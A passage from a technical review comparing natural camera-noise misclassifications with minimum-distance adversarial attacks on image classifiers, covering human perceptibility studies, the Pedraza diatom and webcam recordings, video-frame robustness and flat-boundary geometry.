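| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 0.459 (TOPIQ) | 0.459 |
| cAdv (colour) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 0.169 (PieAPP) | −0.057 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 0.149 (PSNR) | 0.127 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 0.267 (TOPIQ) | 0.267 |
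| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.097 (TOPIQ) | 0.097 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 0.135 (TOPIQ) | 0.135 |

No attack came near the margin. Even for AdvPP, the gap was 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, designed to fool classifiers it had no access to, did about as well as AdvPP when another 50 people rated its images, but also failed the test. The target classifier had been trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks probably needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network.

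The real photographs always came from the same pool, but their average rating fell from about 1.0 to 0.59 when they appeared among AdvPP images. People evidently become more suspicious of all images when the altered ones are harder to spot. Ratings from a single-image test are therefore meaningful only when compared with those of real images from the same session.

The last two columns show how well full-reference scores ranked images within each attack. Of the 15 scores, TOPIQ was the most consistent, but it exceeded 0.3 for only one attack and was slightly negative for another. SSIM was the worst for SemanticAdv, at 0.071, probably because that attack shifts hue and saturation.

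Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks by eight automatic measures combined. Natural Color Fool came first, although people found its images the most obviously modified. This result is weak evidence about full-reference scores, because only one of the eight measures, TOPIQ, is a full-reference score. The other seven compare whole sets of images with the real photographs. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92% of the photographs and AdvPP on 8%, so Natural Color Fool's set was far larger and more varied.

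TOPIQ on its own doesn't rank the attacks well either. Its average scores have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the mean ratings of the altered images and about 0.09 with the gaps between altered and real images. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on just six attacks.

### Why 0.97 and 0.3 can both be right

MAD's correlation of 0.97 in the laboratory and TOPIQ's typical result below 0.3 online come from studies that differ in at least four ways, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

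**The range of visibility.** A wide range makes ranking easy, since any reasonable score can tell invisible noise from severe damage. Suppose a score's predicted ratings vary with a standard deviation of s, and its errors have a standard deviation of e and are unrelated to the predictions. The linear correlation between predicted and actual ratings is then

r = s / √(s² + e²).

In the study by Fezza and colleagues, MAD had a typical error of 0.275 grades and a correlation of 0.977, which implies that the standard deviation of its predicted ratings, s, was about 1.26 grades. With the same error, the correlation would be only 0.31 for a set of images where s was 0.09 grades. Fezza and colleagues combined six attacks at five strengths, while Fazlija and colleagues calculated each correlation within one attack at one setting.

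Someone who compares an image with its original judges how different they look, which is also what a full-reference score measures. Someone who sees the image alone has to judge whether it looks plausible. A grey wall repainted green differs greatly from the original but may look normal, while a small green patch on a face looks wrong at once. Liu and colleagues found that, for the same attacks, removing the original lowered the correlation between L2 distance and observers' judgments from 0.80 to 0.45.

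All 360 laboratory images contained optimised noise, so observers mostly had to judge the amount of noise. The online images contained new colours, altered textures and redrawn backgrounds, which people may find suspicious for many reasons. When Liu and colleagues looked at noise alone, L2's correlation with human judgements reached 0.70 even though observers didn't see the original, so a single-image test doesn't necessarily produce weak correlations.

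Each laboratory image had 18 ratings. Online, 61 participants each rated 50 of the 1,839 Natural Color Fool images, so each image received fewer than two ratings on average. With so few ratings, random differences between raters obscure real differences between images and weaken any correlation. SemanticAdv had about nine ratings per image, which may partly explain its higher correlations. But AdvPP had about ten, and its best correlation was only 0.097, so a shortage of ratings can't fully explain the low correlations.

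None of these studies varies all four factors separately, so it isn't possible to divide the gap between 0.97 and 0.3 exactly among them.

### What carries over to camera noise

The laboratory result is the better guide for comparing camera noise with a minimum-distance attack. Both alter pixel values slightly without altering the content, so the question is how visibly the image differs from the reference. The SCOOTER results become relevant if the crafted image comes from an unrestricted attack, because a full-reference score then gives little indication of whether people would find the image suspicious.

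Even so, a correlation of 0.97 overstates how well MAD or PSNR can work here, because camera noise and minimum-distance attacks both lie near the threshold of visibility, which the laboratory images don't cover well. For FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, the weakest setting was between 0.002 and 0.005, and the next was 0.03. Two frames with sensor noise of 1 level differ by about 1.4 levels per value, which is 0.0055 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1. Camera noise therefore falls between the two settings whichever scale Fezza and colleagues used. The DeepFool images do lie near the threshold, but many had ratings close to 5, so there is little variation for a score to predict.

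Natural frames can also contain more than noise. Lighting flicker, for example, can add substantially to the L2 distance without causing a visible change. Sen and colleagues found that people noticed the PGD pattern on the macaw at an L2 distance of 1,049 but did not notice a smooth loss of contrast until it reached 4,402. A natural frame can therefore be farther from the reference than an attacked image and still look more like it. The reverse can happen when a small movement concentrates the change at an edge.

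None of these studies includes natural camera noise. Fazlija and colleagues used heavily corrupted images, and Sen and colleagues used noisy photographs, but only to catch inattentive participants. Shankar and colleagues asked people to look at natural video frames, but only to discard pairs that no longer looked alike. The nearest evidence on visibility is the Carlini-Wagner result from Liu and colleagues. Those images had an average PSNR of 44 decibels, close to the 45 decibels between two frames with noise of 1 level. After correction for false alarms, people detected about 19% of them in side-by-side comparisons. But many of the images were enlarged thumbnails, and the attack's noise has a different pattern from a sensor's, so the figure is at best a rough indication for camera frames.

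An experimenter can fill this gap with a small side-by-side test. Each trial shows the reference next to one of four images: an identical copy, a correctly classified frame, a misclassified frame, or an attacked copy. The identical copies give the false-alarm rate, and the correctly classified frames show whether ordinary camera noise is visible. If people detect the misclassified frames no more often than the correctly classified ones, the natural errors don't depend on a visible change.

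With 100 independent judgements of each kind, chance typically shifts the difference between two detection rates by about 4 or 5 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish 5% from 23%, but not 5% from 10%. The experimenter should also check that participants are paying attention. Liu and colleagues got almost random answers on 200 questionnaires from paid online workers, who flagged about half of the identical pairs and half of the completely different ones.

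## What direct comparisons have found

Pedraza and colleagues made the most direct comparison of camera errors and crafted errors, measuring both on the same recordings with the same scores. In all five recordings, the camera errors were farther from their references than the crafted errors were. The direction of this result is sound, although several of the published numbers are unreliable. The camera frames' distances probably reflect ordinary sensor noise rather than anything specific to the errors.

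### Five recordings of still objects

Pedraza and colleagues filmed a single diatom, a kind of alga, with a camera fixed to a microscope and cropped each frame to 416 by 416 pixels. They had trained YOLOv2, a network that finds and labels objects in images, to recognize diatoms. In 33 of 90 frames, it labelled the diatom as *Cocconeis* instead of its true genus, *Cymbella*, although the frames looked identical. They then ran an untargeted HopSkipJump attack on the frames, limited to 100 iterations, and report that it fooled the network on 69 of the 90.

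The other four recordings show household objects in front of a webcam: a ballpoint pen at two angles, a whistle, and a pen filmed with a different webcam. The network here was Xception, whose top answer is right for 79% of ImageNet test pictures. As with the pen in the first section, the experimenters moved each object until the label began to flicker, then captured 100 frames. They attacked the correctly classified frames with HopSkipJump, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, again with at most 100 iterations.

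The table gives the average L2 distances.

| Recording | Camera errors | HopSkipJump | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diatom | 6.80 | 2.07 | not run | not run |
| Pen, first angle | 3.89 | 2.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pen, second angle | 3.97 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Whistle | 2.65 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pen, other webcam | 3.09 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The quality scores mostly agree with L2. These are the results for the diatom and for the pen at the first angle.

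| Score | Diatom, camera | Diatom, HopSkipJump | Pen, camera | Pen, three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| VIF | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| IFC | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| MAD | 74.26 | 4.41 | 43.37 | 0.00 to 9.71 |
| PSNR | 44.39 | 55.98 | 31.88 | 38.09 to 47.75 |

The only exception in the five recordings is HopSkipJump's SSIM of 0.95 on the pen, just below the 0.96 for the camera frames. HopSkipJump probably had not finished its search there, since the other two attacks found errors at less than a third of its distance.

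MAD exaggerates the difference between the webcam frames and the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images. At the network's input size, the L2 distances imply that webcam frames typically differ by 1.3 to 2 intensity levels, just above the threshold at which MAD starts to count errors on a mid-grey background. The changes in the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images are well below that threshold, which helps explain how the webcam frames can score 43 and these images exactly 0.

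### Noise and attacks often lead to the same wrong label

Pedraza and colleagues also counted how often the pen received each wrong label. Each column of the table covers 49 images. The camera column contains fractions because it averages the counts from 100 random samples of the failing frames.

| Label | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | HopSkipJump | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw | 19 | 19 | 17 | 13.0 |
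| Paddle | 13 | 14 | 3 | 21.0 |
| Speedboat | 7 | 10 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Fountain pen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Five other labels | 9 | 6 | 14 | 6.6 |

Over the nine labels, the linear correlation with the camera errors is 0.87 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.89 for DeepFool and 0.28 for HopSkipJump. Recalculating from the full list of counts gives the same values. Without the two most common labels, "screw" and "paddle", the correlation rises to 0.96 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.98 for DeepFool.

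HopSkipJump's low correlation depends more on which labels are included. The calculation leaves out the 991 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels that neither the camera nor any attack produced. Counting them as zeros raises HopSkipJump's correlation to 0.61 and the other two only to 0.92 and 0.93. HopSkipJump still has the lowest correlation with the camera, perhaps because it starts from a noisy image and may stop at a point on the decision boundary that isn't the nearest.

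Pedraza and colleagues conclude that these wrong classes lie close to the pen for both kinds of error. The counts support this for one object and one network. However, the counts do not include "revolver", the top answer in 60% of the frames in the recording described earlier. They must therefore come from other positions of the pen, and the neighbouring labels evidently change when it moves.

### What the camera distances measure

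The checks from here to the discussion of video are not in the paper, but they use its published numbers.

For the diatom, the camera distances are measured from the first frame of the recording, while the attack distances are almost certainly measured from the frame that the attack altered. An attacked copy of a later frame keeps that frame's sensor noise, so it would normally be about as far from the first frame as the later frame is, roughly 6.8 units rather than 2.07. Therefore, only the camera distance includes the two-frame noise floor.

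Pedraza and colleagues describe calculating scores for both correctly classified and misclassified frames, but their tables contain only the misclassified ones. Without the distances from the first frame to the correctly classified frames, the comparison has no control. Pedraza and colleagues also note that some frames with similar quality scores received different labels. If this holds throughout the recording, the misclassified frames are no noisier than the others.

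The small spread of the diatom distances also suggests ordinary sensor noise. They average 6.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a simple model of independent sensor noise, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.01 for an image of this size. Any frame with the same amount of noise would therefore lie at almost the same distance as the failing frames. The webcam distances also look like ordinary sensor noise, since they correspond to a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.4 levels in each frame.

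The noise may not be purely random. In the difference images for the pen and the whistle, Pedraza and colleagues observe that most of the change lies on the object, even when both images are camera frames. Independent sensor noise would also affect the background. Video compression could have smoothed the background, or slight vibration could have shifted the object's edges.

Moving the object until the label flickers brings the image close to the decision boundary. This shortens the distance an attack has to cover but doesn't change the amount of camera noise, so the ratio of the noise distance to the attack distance is probably larger than it would be for a randomly placed pen.

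### Errors in the published figures

Pedraza and colleagues report a 63% rate of natural errors for the diatom, but 33 errors in 90 frames is 37%. 63% is the share of frames the network classified correctly.

If 33 frames were already misclassified, only 57 could be spoiled, yet the attack is credited with 69 successes. At least 12 of these must have started from misclassified frames. A frame that is already misclassified needs no change, so including it could lower the average distance. Alternatively, any change of label may have counted as a success, in which case some successes could have turned a wrong label into the right one.

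The two PSNR values for the diatom differ by 11.6 decibels, a factor of about 14 in squared error, although Pedraza and colleagues describe them as similar. As mentioned earlier, the notes under their tables also reverse the direction of PSNR.

Between the first and second angles of the pen, PSNR improves from 31.9 to 36.2 decibels, even though the L2 distance of the camera frames rises slightly, from 3.89 to 3.97, which should lower PSNR a little.

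The mismatch is easier to see by calculating how many values each image must have contained for both numbers to be right.

| Recording | Values implied by L2 and PSNR | Values expected |
|---|---|---|
| Diatom | 1,270,000 | 173,056, or 519,168 if stored in three channels |
| Pen, first angle | 23,000 | 268,203 |
| Pen, second angle | 66,000 | 268,203 |
| Whistle | 138,000 | 268,203 |
| Pen, other webcam | 43,000 | 268,203 |

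A single wrong value range would scale all four webcam results by the same factor, so it can't explain why they differ from one another. The order in which a program averages the frames matters only if the distances vary a lot from frame to frame, and the diatom's distances hardly vary.

The diatom's published SSIM of 0.60 is also inconsistent with its PSNR of 44.39 decibels. That PSNR corresponds to a typical difference of 1.5 levels, which should give an SSIM of about 0.96 even in a blank area and more in a detailed one. The text nevertheless describes the structural similarity as high.

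Pedraza and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which noise is larger. Their abstract describes the camera errors as farther from the originals, and their tables support this. But when discussing the difference images, they write that the adversarial noise is larger than the natural noise and cite the metrics as support. They may have been misled by the brightness of these images, which depends on how each one was scaled for display.

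The study also concludes that the webcam adds much less noise than the microscope camera. VIF and MAD support this, but PSNR contradicts it, since the diatom frames have the highest PSNR of any of its camera frames.

### A possible rounding floor

The Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool distances stay between 0.67 and 0.71 for both objects, every angle and both webcams. With the second webcam, the HopSkipJump distance is also 0.71. Three different algorithms would not normally agree so closely, and the distance to the decision boundary should vary more from scene to scene.

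Much of this distance may be rounding error, which typically comes to 0.59 for colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Shrinking a webcam frame to the network's input size produces fractional pixel values. If the program saves the attacked copy as whole numbers but keeps the fractions in the reference, the comparison includes a rounding error at every value, however small the attack was.

The squares of independent errors add, so removing a floor of 0.59 from the published distances leaves between 0.32 and 0.40. This range is plausible because Carlini and Wagner reported an average of 0.32 for their attack at this image size, though on a different network. It is still rather high for scenes that were already flickering. The hypothesis fails if the distances were measured at another image size or if the attacked images were never rounded, and only the original files could confirm or rule it out.

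If it is correct, the published distances for the attacks are too large, and the true gap between camera errors and crafted errors is wider than it appears in the tables.

### What still holds

None of these problems reverses the main result, which is that within each recording the camera errors are farther away than the Carlini-Wagner images by both L2 and PSNR. In the webcam recordings, they are 4.0 to 5.8 times as far by L2 and 3.0 to 6.2 times as far by a ratio calculated from PSNR.

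The choice of flickering scenes inflates this ratio, but the gap would probably exist without it. Carlini and Wagner's average distance of 0.32 comes from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and even the least noisy webcam recording has a distance of 2.65. The crafted perturbation for a typical photograph therefore seems to be well within the range of a webcam's noise.

The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that natural errors *need* larger changes. A misclassified noisy frame may be no farther from the reference than a correctly classified one, and a much smaller change in the right direction would have been enough to cause an error. The study also can't establish how the gap varies between scenes, because it has only five, and hundreds of nearly identical frames don't count as more scenes.

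The result also applies only to minimum-distance attacks. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels has an L2 distance of 16.2 at this image size, four to six times that of the webcam frames. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures, reports SSIM scores for attacks that limit the change to each value. The average SSIM is 0.85 with a limit of 8 levels, 0.63 with 16 and 0.47 with 32. The webcam frames score 0.92 to 0.96, so even the mildest of these attacks is more distorted by this measure, though the two sets of scores come from different pictures. *RAID* explicitly avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible.

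### Neighbouring frames in ordinary video

Gu and colleagues compared natural changes with attacks on a far larger scale, but they measured only L∞ distance and did not keep the scene still. Across 10,000 pairs of video frames taken 66 milliseconds apart, the L∞ distance averaged 213, as mentioned earlier, with a standard deviation of 49. Studies of attacks usually allow an L∞ distance of at most 16, and only 1.6% of the pairs were that close.

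They then looked at pairs in which the network classified the reference frame correctly and its neighbour incorrectly. Less than 0.01% of these pairs were within the limit of 16. If these pairs are a subset of the 10,000, none were within the limit, because even one would be at least 0.01%. The abstract puts the share outside the limit at 99.9%, but the figure in the text implies more than 99.99%.

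Motion is the most likely reason for such large distances, because a single pixel on a moving edge is enough to produce one. An object that takes five seconds to cross a picture 640 pixels wide moves between eight and nine pixels in 66 milliseconds. If the object is a white cup in front of a dark wall, that movement produces an L∞ distance close to the maximum.

Sensor noise alone would give a much smaller maximum difference. In the simple noise model, the largest of 268,203 differences is typically about 4.7 times their standard deviation, or 6 to 9 levels for the webcam recordings. Real sensors also produce occasional outliers, so the true value could be higher, but the pen frames may well fall within the limit of 16 that nearly all the failing video frames exceed. Whether natural errors fall within the usual range of attacks therefore depends greatly on whether there is motion.

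The robustness tests by Gu and colleagues also suggest that motion matters. They trained 24 networks and correlated each network's robustness to neighbouring frames with its robustness to simulated changes. The correlation was 0.97 for small image shifts, 0.96 for changes in colour saturation and 0.65 for Gaussian noise. Given the high correlation for saturation, lighting could matter too, or networks that are better overall may handle all of these changes better.

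Because L∞ says little about the total amount of change, these figures can't be compared with the L2 results for the pen.

About 1.6% of all pairs were within an L∞ distance of 16, but a far smaller share of the failing pairs was, which suggests that pairs with almost no movement seldom cause errors. Gu and colleagues also found that networks were more likely to classify both frames correctly when the frames were closer in time. The size of the change therefore seems to matter in moving video, though the diatom recording gives no sign of this effect.

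### Do the errors remain when the frames look alike?

Shankar and colleagues criticised the video study because nobody had checked that the neighbouring frames still looked alike. Fast movement could hide or blur the object, making an error unsurprising. They built their own human-reviewed collections from two sources of video, including a subset of the reference frames from Gu and colleagues.

The reviewers rejected 19% of the pairs as visibly different or wrongly labelled. These pairs were up to ten frames apart, so the share would probably be lower for pairs 66 milliseconds apart. The reviewers also added missing labels to 41% of the reference frames they kept from the shared video source. If a picture contains a dog and a person but only the dog has a label, a network that switches from "dog" to "person" appears to make an error, even though both answers are right.

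Shankar and colleagues count a scene as correct only if the network labels every similar-looking neighbour correctly. By this standard, even after the review, the networks' accuracy dropped by a median of 16 percentage points in one collection and 10 in the other. The accuracy of Xception, the network from the pen experiment, fell from 63.2% to 47.6% in the collection with the shared frames.

These drops are much larger than the roughly 3% that Shankar and colleagues cite from the earlier study, mainly because Shankar and colleagues score the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames instead of an average one. Choosing the worst frame makes the test a little more like an attack, although the choice is limited to frames the camera recorded.

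To find out how much visible changes had contributed to the drop in accuracy, they tested one network with and without the human review. In the first collection, the review reduced the drop from 16.2 to 14.4 points, so visible changes and bad labels account for only a small part of it. Most of the errors remain among frames that people judged to be similar. This is the same basic finding as with the pen, but it covers thousands of scenes that nobody had arranged to make a label change.

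### Other cameras and newer models

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, independently observed an error in two phone photographs of a water bottle, taken about a second apart without touching the phone. MobileNetV2, a small network, labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

Cidon and colleagues measured how often labels change across different cameras. They used five phones to photograph the same pictures on a computer screen in a darkened room. For 14 to 17% of the pictures, the classifier gave a correct label to at least one phone's photograph and a clearly wrong label to at least one other. The phones differ in colour processing and lenses as well as noise, so this isn't the rate at which labels change between consecutive frames from one camera. Labels for repeated photographs from the same phone disagreed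 much less often.

Some of their tests removed the camera from the comparison. They saved the same raw photographs as JPEG files at three quality settings. Accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the photographs were classified correctly at one setting and incorrectly at another. Converting raw photographs with two different programs produced disagreements on 14% of them. In most unstable cases, the network had low confidence in its answer, right or wrong, as expected near the decision boundary. For another group of photographs, it was very confident with one phone and unsure with another.

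No independent group seems to have published a repeat of the pen and diatom measurements, or a matching comparison of camera noise and minimum-distance attacks on a current model, though recent papers contain parts of such a comparison.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests attacks that, like HopSkipJump, use only the returned label. One target is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. In untargeted attacks on it, the proposed method averages an SSIM of 0.996 and an LPIPS of 0.010. A rival method that achieves a smaller L2 distance scores slightly worse on both, at 0.992 and 0.022. Both SSIM values are higher than the 0.92 to 0.96 between webcam frames. The amount of camera noise doesn't depend on the network, so crafted errors are probably still closer to the original image than the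 next frame from an ordinary webcam would be. These results don't show how often that next frame would fool a vision transformer.

Liu and colleagues measured how far common perturbations (ordinary image edits) move the output of two families of general-purpose vision models, CLIP and DINO v2. CLIP's transformer versions were more stable than its older convolutional ones under every edit. But the larger transformer was less stable than the smaller one, so a bigger model isn't necessarily more stable under small natural changes.

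The closest recent comparison is *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images instead of object classifiers. It compares crafted perturbations with JPEG compression, blur and noise, which simulate natural changes. At similar LPIPS scores, the crafted perturbations generally harmed the detectors more. However, JPEG compression had low LPIPS scores even when it introduced obvious artefacts, so LPIPS is a doubtful basis for matching crafted and natural perturbations.

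The harder-to-notice version of the detector attack changes images less than the mildest attacks in *RAID* when measured by SSIM, but more when measured by LPIPS. At the strength that reduced the detector to chance performance, it had an SSIM of about 0.96 and an LPIPS of about 0.24, compared with 0.85 and 0.09 for the *RAID* attacks. The two papers use different pictures and possibly different versions of LPIPS, so neither score can establish which attack stays closer to the original images.

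## Why natural errors lie farther away than crafted ones

A crafted perturbation points almost straight at the decision boundary, while nearly all of a random perturbation runs parallel to it. Random noise therefore has to be much longer than a crafted perturbation to cause the same error. For images the size of those in the pen experiment, a simple geometric model predicts a ratio in the hundreds. Pedraza and colleagues found a ratio of only about 4 to 6, which this model does not explain.

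### A flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d. Let u be the direction that leads straight to it, written as n numbers whose squares add up to 1. A perturbation v takes the image across the boundary if

v_1u_1 + v_2u_2 + … + v_nu_n ≥ d.

The left side is how far v moves the image towards the boundary. An attacker who knows u can move the image d units along u, so the L2 distance is d, the smallest possible.

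If every value changes independently by Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the progress along u is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, because the squares of u's entries add up to 1. But the perturbation is about σ√n long, so its typical progress is only about 1/√n of its length. A random step on a map typically covers about 70% of its length along the north–south line, but in 268,203 dimensions, √n is about 518 and the share falls to about 0.2%.

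The share p of noisy copies that cross the boundary is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this relation to calculate how far an attack should need to move an image, given how often noise causes errors. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate p of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a length of about 52 for three-colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, its length would be 5.54, but with the same σ and error rate the boundary would still be 0.23 away.

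| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the boundary | Length of the noise divided by that distance, for 268,203 values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 109 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 168 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 223 |
| 10% | 1.28σ | 404 |
| 37% | 0.33σ | 1,560 |

Even noise that causes an error only once in a million tries is about a hundred times as long as the shortest attack.

### The √n result and its conditions

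Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure how far an image must move along a random line before its label changes. They prove that for a flat boundary this distance is of the order of √n × d, where n is the number of pixel values and d is the shortest distance to the boundary. The median is about 1.5 times √n × d. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average distance of 0.32 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a typical random direction would require about 245, which changes a typical pixel value by nearly half its full range.

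If an attacker can only combine m randomly chosen directions out of n, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(n/m) × d, where d is the minimum distance with all directions available. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs only 10 times the minimum distance, so a small amount of choice removes most of the gap. Picking the worst of many random frames helps far less. Among 100 frames with independent noise, the noise in the worst frame moves the image about 2.5σ toward the boundary, where σ is the noise's standard deviation per pixel. This is still a tiny fraction of the noise's total length.

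Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(n/m) rule on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. However, the tests went no lower than 1% of the directions, whereas purely random noise corresponds to a single direction.

Real boundaries curve, and the theorem for curved boundaries has a strict condition. At every point on the boundary between two labels, a large ball must fit on each side and touch the boundary there. For a single random direction, the ball's radius must be at least 5n times the distance d to the boundary. With d = 0.32 and n = 268,203 values, the radius must be more than 400,000 units, while no two images of this size are more than 518 units apart. Only an almost perfectly flat boundary meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Fawzi and colleagues point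 out that milder conditions work for boundaries of a known shape. Still, the proof alone can't establish that the √n rule holds for a real network.

### How well real networks fit

Ford and colleagues directly tested how errors under noise relate to attacks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested networks trained normally, networks trained on noisy images, and one network trained on attacked images. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat decision boundary. The plotted points are medians of groups of 50 images, so individual images may fit less well. The network trained on attacked images deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

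Two examples from Ford and colleagues show how large the deviations can be. On a small photograph, the predicted distance was 0.081 and PGD found an error at 0.159. The caption gives an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04, which would predict 0.115. The published prediction matches a rate of 2.1%, so a decimal point is probably misplaced. On a picture of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246 and a targeted attack found an error at 0.189. An untargeted attack found another label at just 0.024. If that boundary were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. Ford and colleagues report only how often noise produced the targeted label, which was 0.1% of the time, so we can't tell from this example whether the closer boundary is flat.

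The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far the typical noisy copy can be from an error, whatever the boundary's shape. If a share p of the noisy copies are errors, with p below 50%, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the classifier, since any other shape with the same error rate brings errors at least as close to the typical noisy copy. The limit doesn't apply to the clean image at the centre, which can lie farther from an error. Ford and colleagues measured the distances from noisy copies to errors for five networks and found them close to the limit.

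The error rate under noise is therefore a useful check on a crafted distance. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that hide the gradient, so attacks miss errors that still exist. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check can also miss a real improvement. A network for handwritten digits trained on attacks resisted small perturbations better but did no better under noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is far from flat.

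### The camera results don't fit

In the webcam recordings, the L2 distances between frames correspond to differences of about 0.005 to 0.008 per value. With the second webcam, the classifier mislabeled nearly half the frames. Even if only 10% had failed, a flat boundary would be at most 1.28 standard deviations from the scene, which is 1.28 × 0.0077, or about 0.01. The published distances for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are around 0.7. A flat boundary that far away would be almost 90 standard deviations from the scene, and independent noise would never reach it.

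The diatom recording has the same problem. Its frame difference of 6.80 and error rate of 37% imply a crafted distance of about 0.005, but HopSkipJump's average distance was 2.07.

Rounding could explain much of this discrepancy. Saving the image in whole numbers would erase an attack of length 0.01 spread over the whole image, so if the reference kept its fractions, as suggested earlier, the measured distance is mostly rounding error. The usual estimate of that error, 0.59, is below the published 0.7, but it assumes that the fractions are spread evenly. If shrinking the frame averaged its pixels in pairs, half of the values would end in exactly .5 and the rounding error would be 0.72, which could account for the whole distance.

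Attack settings are a good explanation for HopSkipJump's large perturbations. Pedraza and colleagues note that finding very small ones can take up to 20,000 iterations, and they allowed only 100. The settings don't explain the results of the other two attacks well, because DeepFool should reach a nearby flat boundary almost immediately, and two algorithms that work so differently are unlikely to overshoot by the same amount.

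**Correlated noise** makes the prediction too small. The calculation assumes that every value varies independently, but compression, vibration and flicker change many values together. Such noise can move an image much farther towards the boundary than independent noise of the same length. For the pen at the first angle, about 18% of the frame difference would have to point towards the boundary to cover the published distance, or 9% after subtracting the usual rounding error. The typical share for independent noise is 0.2%. *Noise Is Inside Me!* offers some indirect support. It uses image filters to extract camera-like noise patterns and builds attacks from them. This shows that such patterns can be harmful when an algorithm adds them to an image, but not that cameras often produce harmful ones.

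Curved boundaries can leave a noise-free picture far from any error even when many noisy copies of it fail. They explain the attack results less well, because the attacks started from real frames, which already contained noise. The isoperimetric limit applies to those frames whatever the shape of the boundary. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, curvature can't increase a typical frame's distance to the nearest error from 0.01 to 0.7. The limit can be much looser for correlated noise, because it then depends on the standard deviation in the noisiest direction.

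Rounding and correlated noise are therefore the most likely causes, and both may contribute. An experimenter can distinguish them by using unrounded values to calculate how far each frame difference extends along the crafted perturbation. If the result is typically around 0.005, the noise behaves as if it were independent and the published crafted distance is too large. If it is around 0.3, the noise is correlated in a direction that affects the classifier.

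### What direction adds to length

A perturbation's progress is its length times the cosine of its angle to u. The cosine is 1 for a perfect minimum-distance attack and typically about 0.002 for independent noise at this image size. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient value, which lowers its cosine to about 0.8 if those values follow a bell curve. An FGSM perturbation of 8 levels per value, with an L2 distance of 16.2, would then progress about 13 units. Randomly raising or lowering every value by 8 levels produces the same L2 distance but typically moves the image only 0.03 units towards or away from the boundary.

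Calculating the cosine requires the direction u, which near a flat boundary is the direction w that DeepFool follows. An attack that has access only to labels can instead use the direction from the reference to the closest error found.

Frequency describes the same effect more generally. Any perturbation is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness (low frequency) to fine pixel-level detail (high frequency). Independent noise is equally strong at all frequencies on average, while smoothing and compression usually leave noise stronger at low frequencies. If noise occupies only 1% of the wave patterns, its typical progress along u is 10 times that of independent noise of the same length when u lies entirely within that 1%, and zero when u lies entirely outside it.

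Ford and colleagues found that the pattern of noise can strongly affect accuracy. They trained a network on images with Gaussian noise and tested it on the noisiest images in ImageNet-C. It classified 57% correctly when they added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used the published files, which were JPEG-compressed after the noise was added. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The effect depends largely on training. Averaged over all five noise levels, compression lowered this network's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, but an ordinary network's only from 40.3% to 36.6%. The noise-trained network had probably learned to ignore specifically noise that is independent at each pixel.

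Good evidence on the frequency content of crafted perturbations is harder to find. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise images and changed them until a network confidently assigned a chosen label. For ordinary networks, the resulting images had a flat frequency spectrum. For networks that resist attacks, the images were stronger at low frequencies, though less so than photographs. These spectra describe the finished images, not the changes made to them. Because a very small change is enough to make an ordinary network assign the chosen label, the flat spectrum may be that of the starting noise.

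### Classifiers that seem stable

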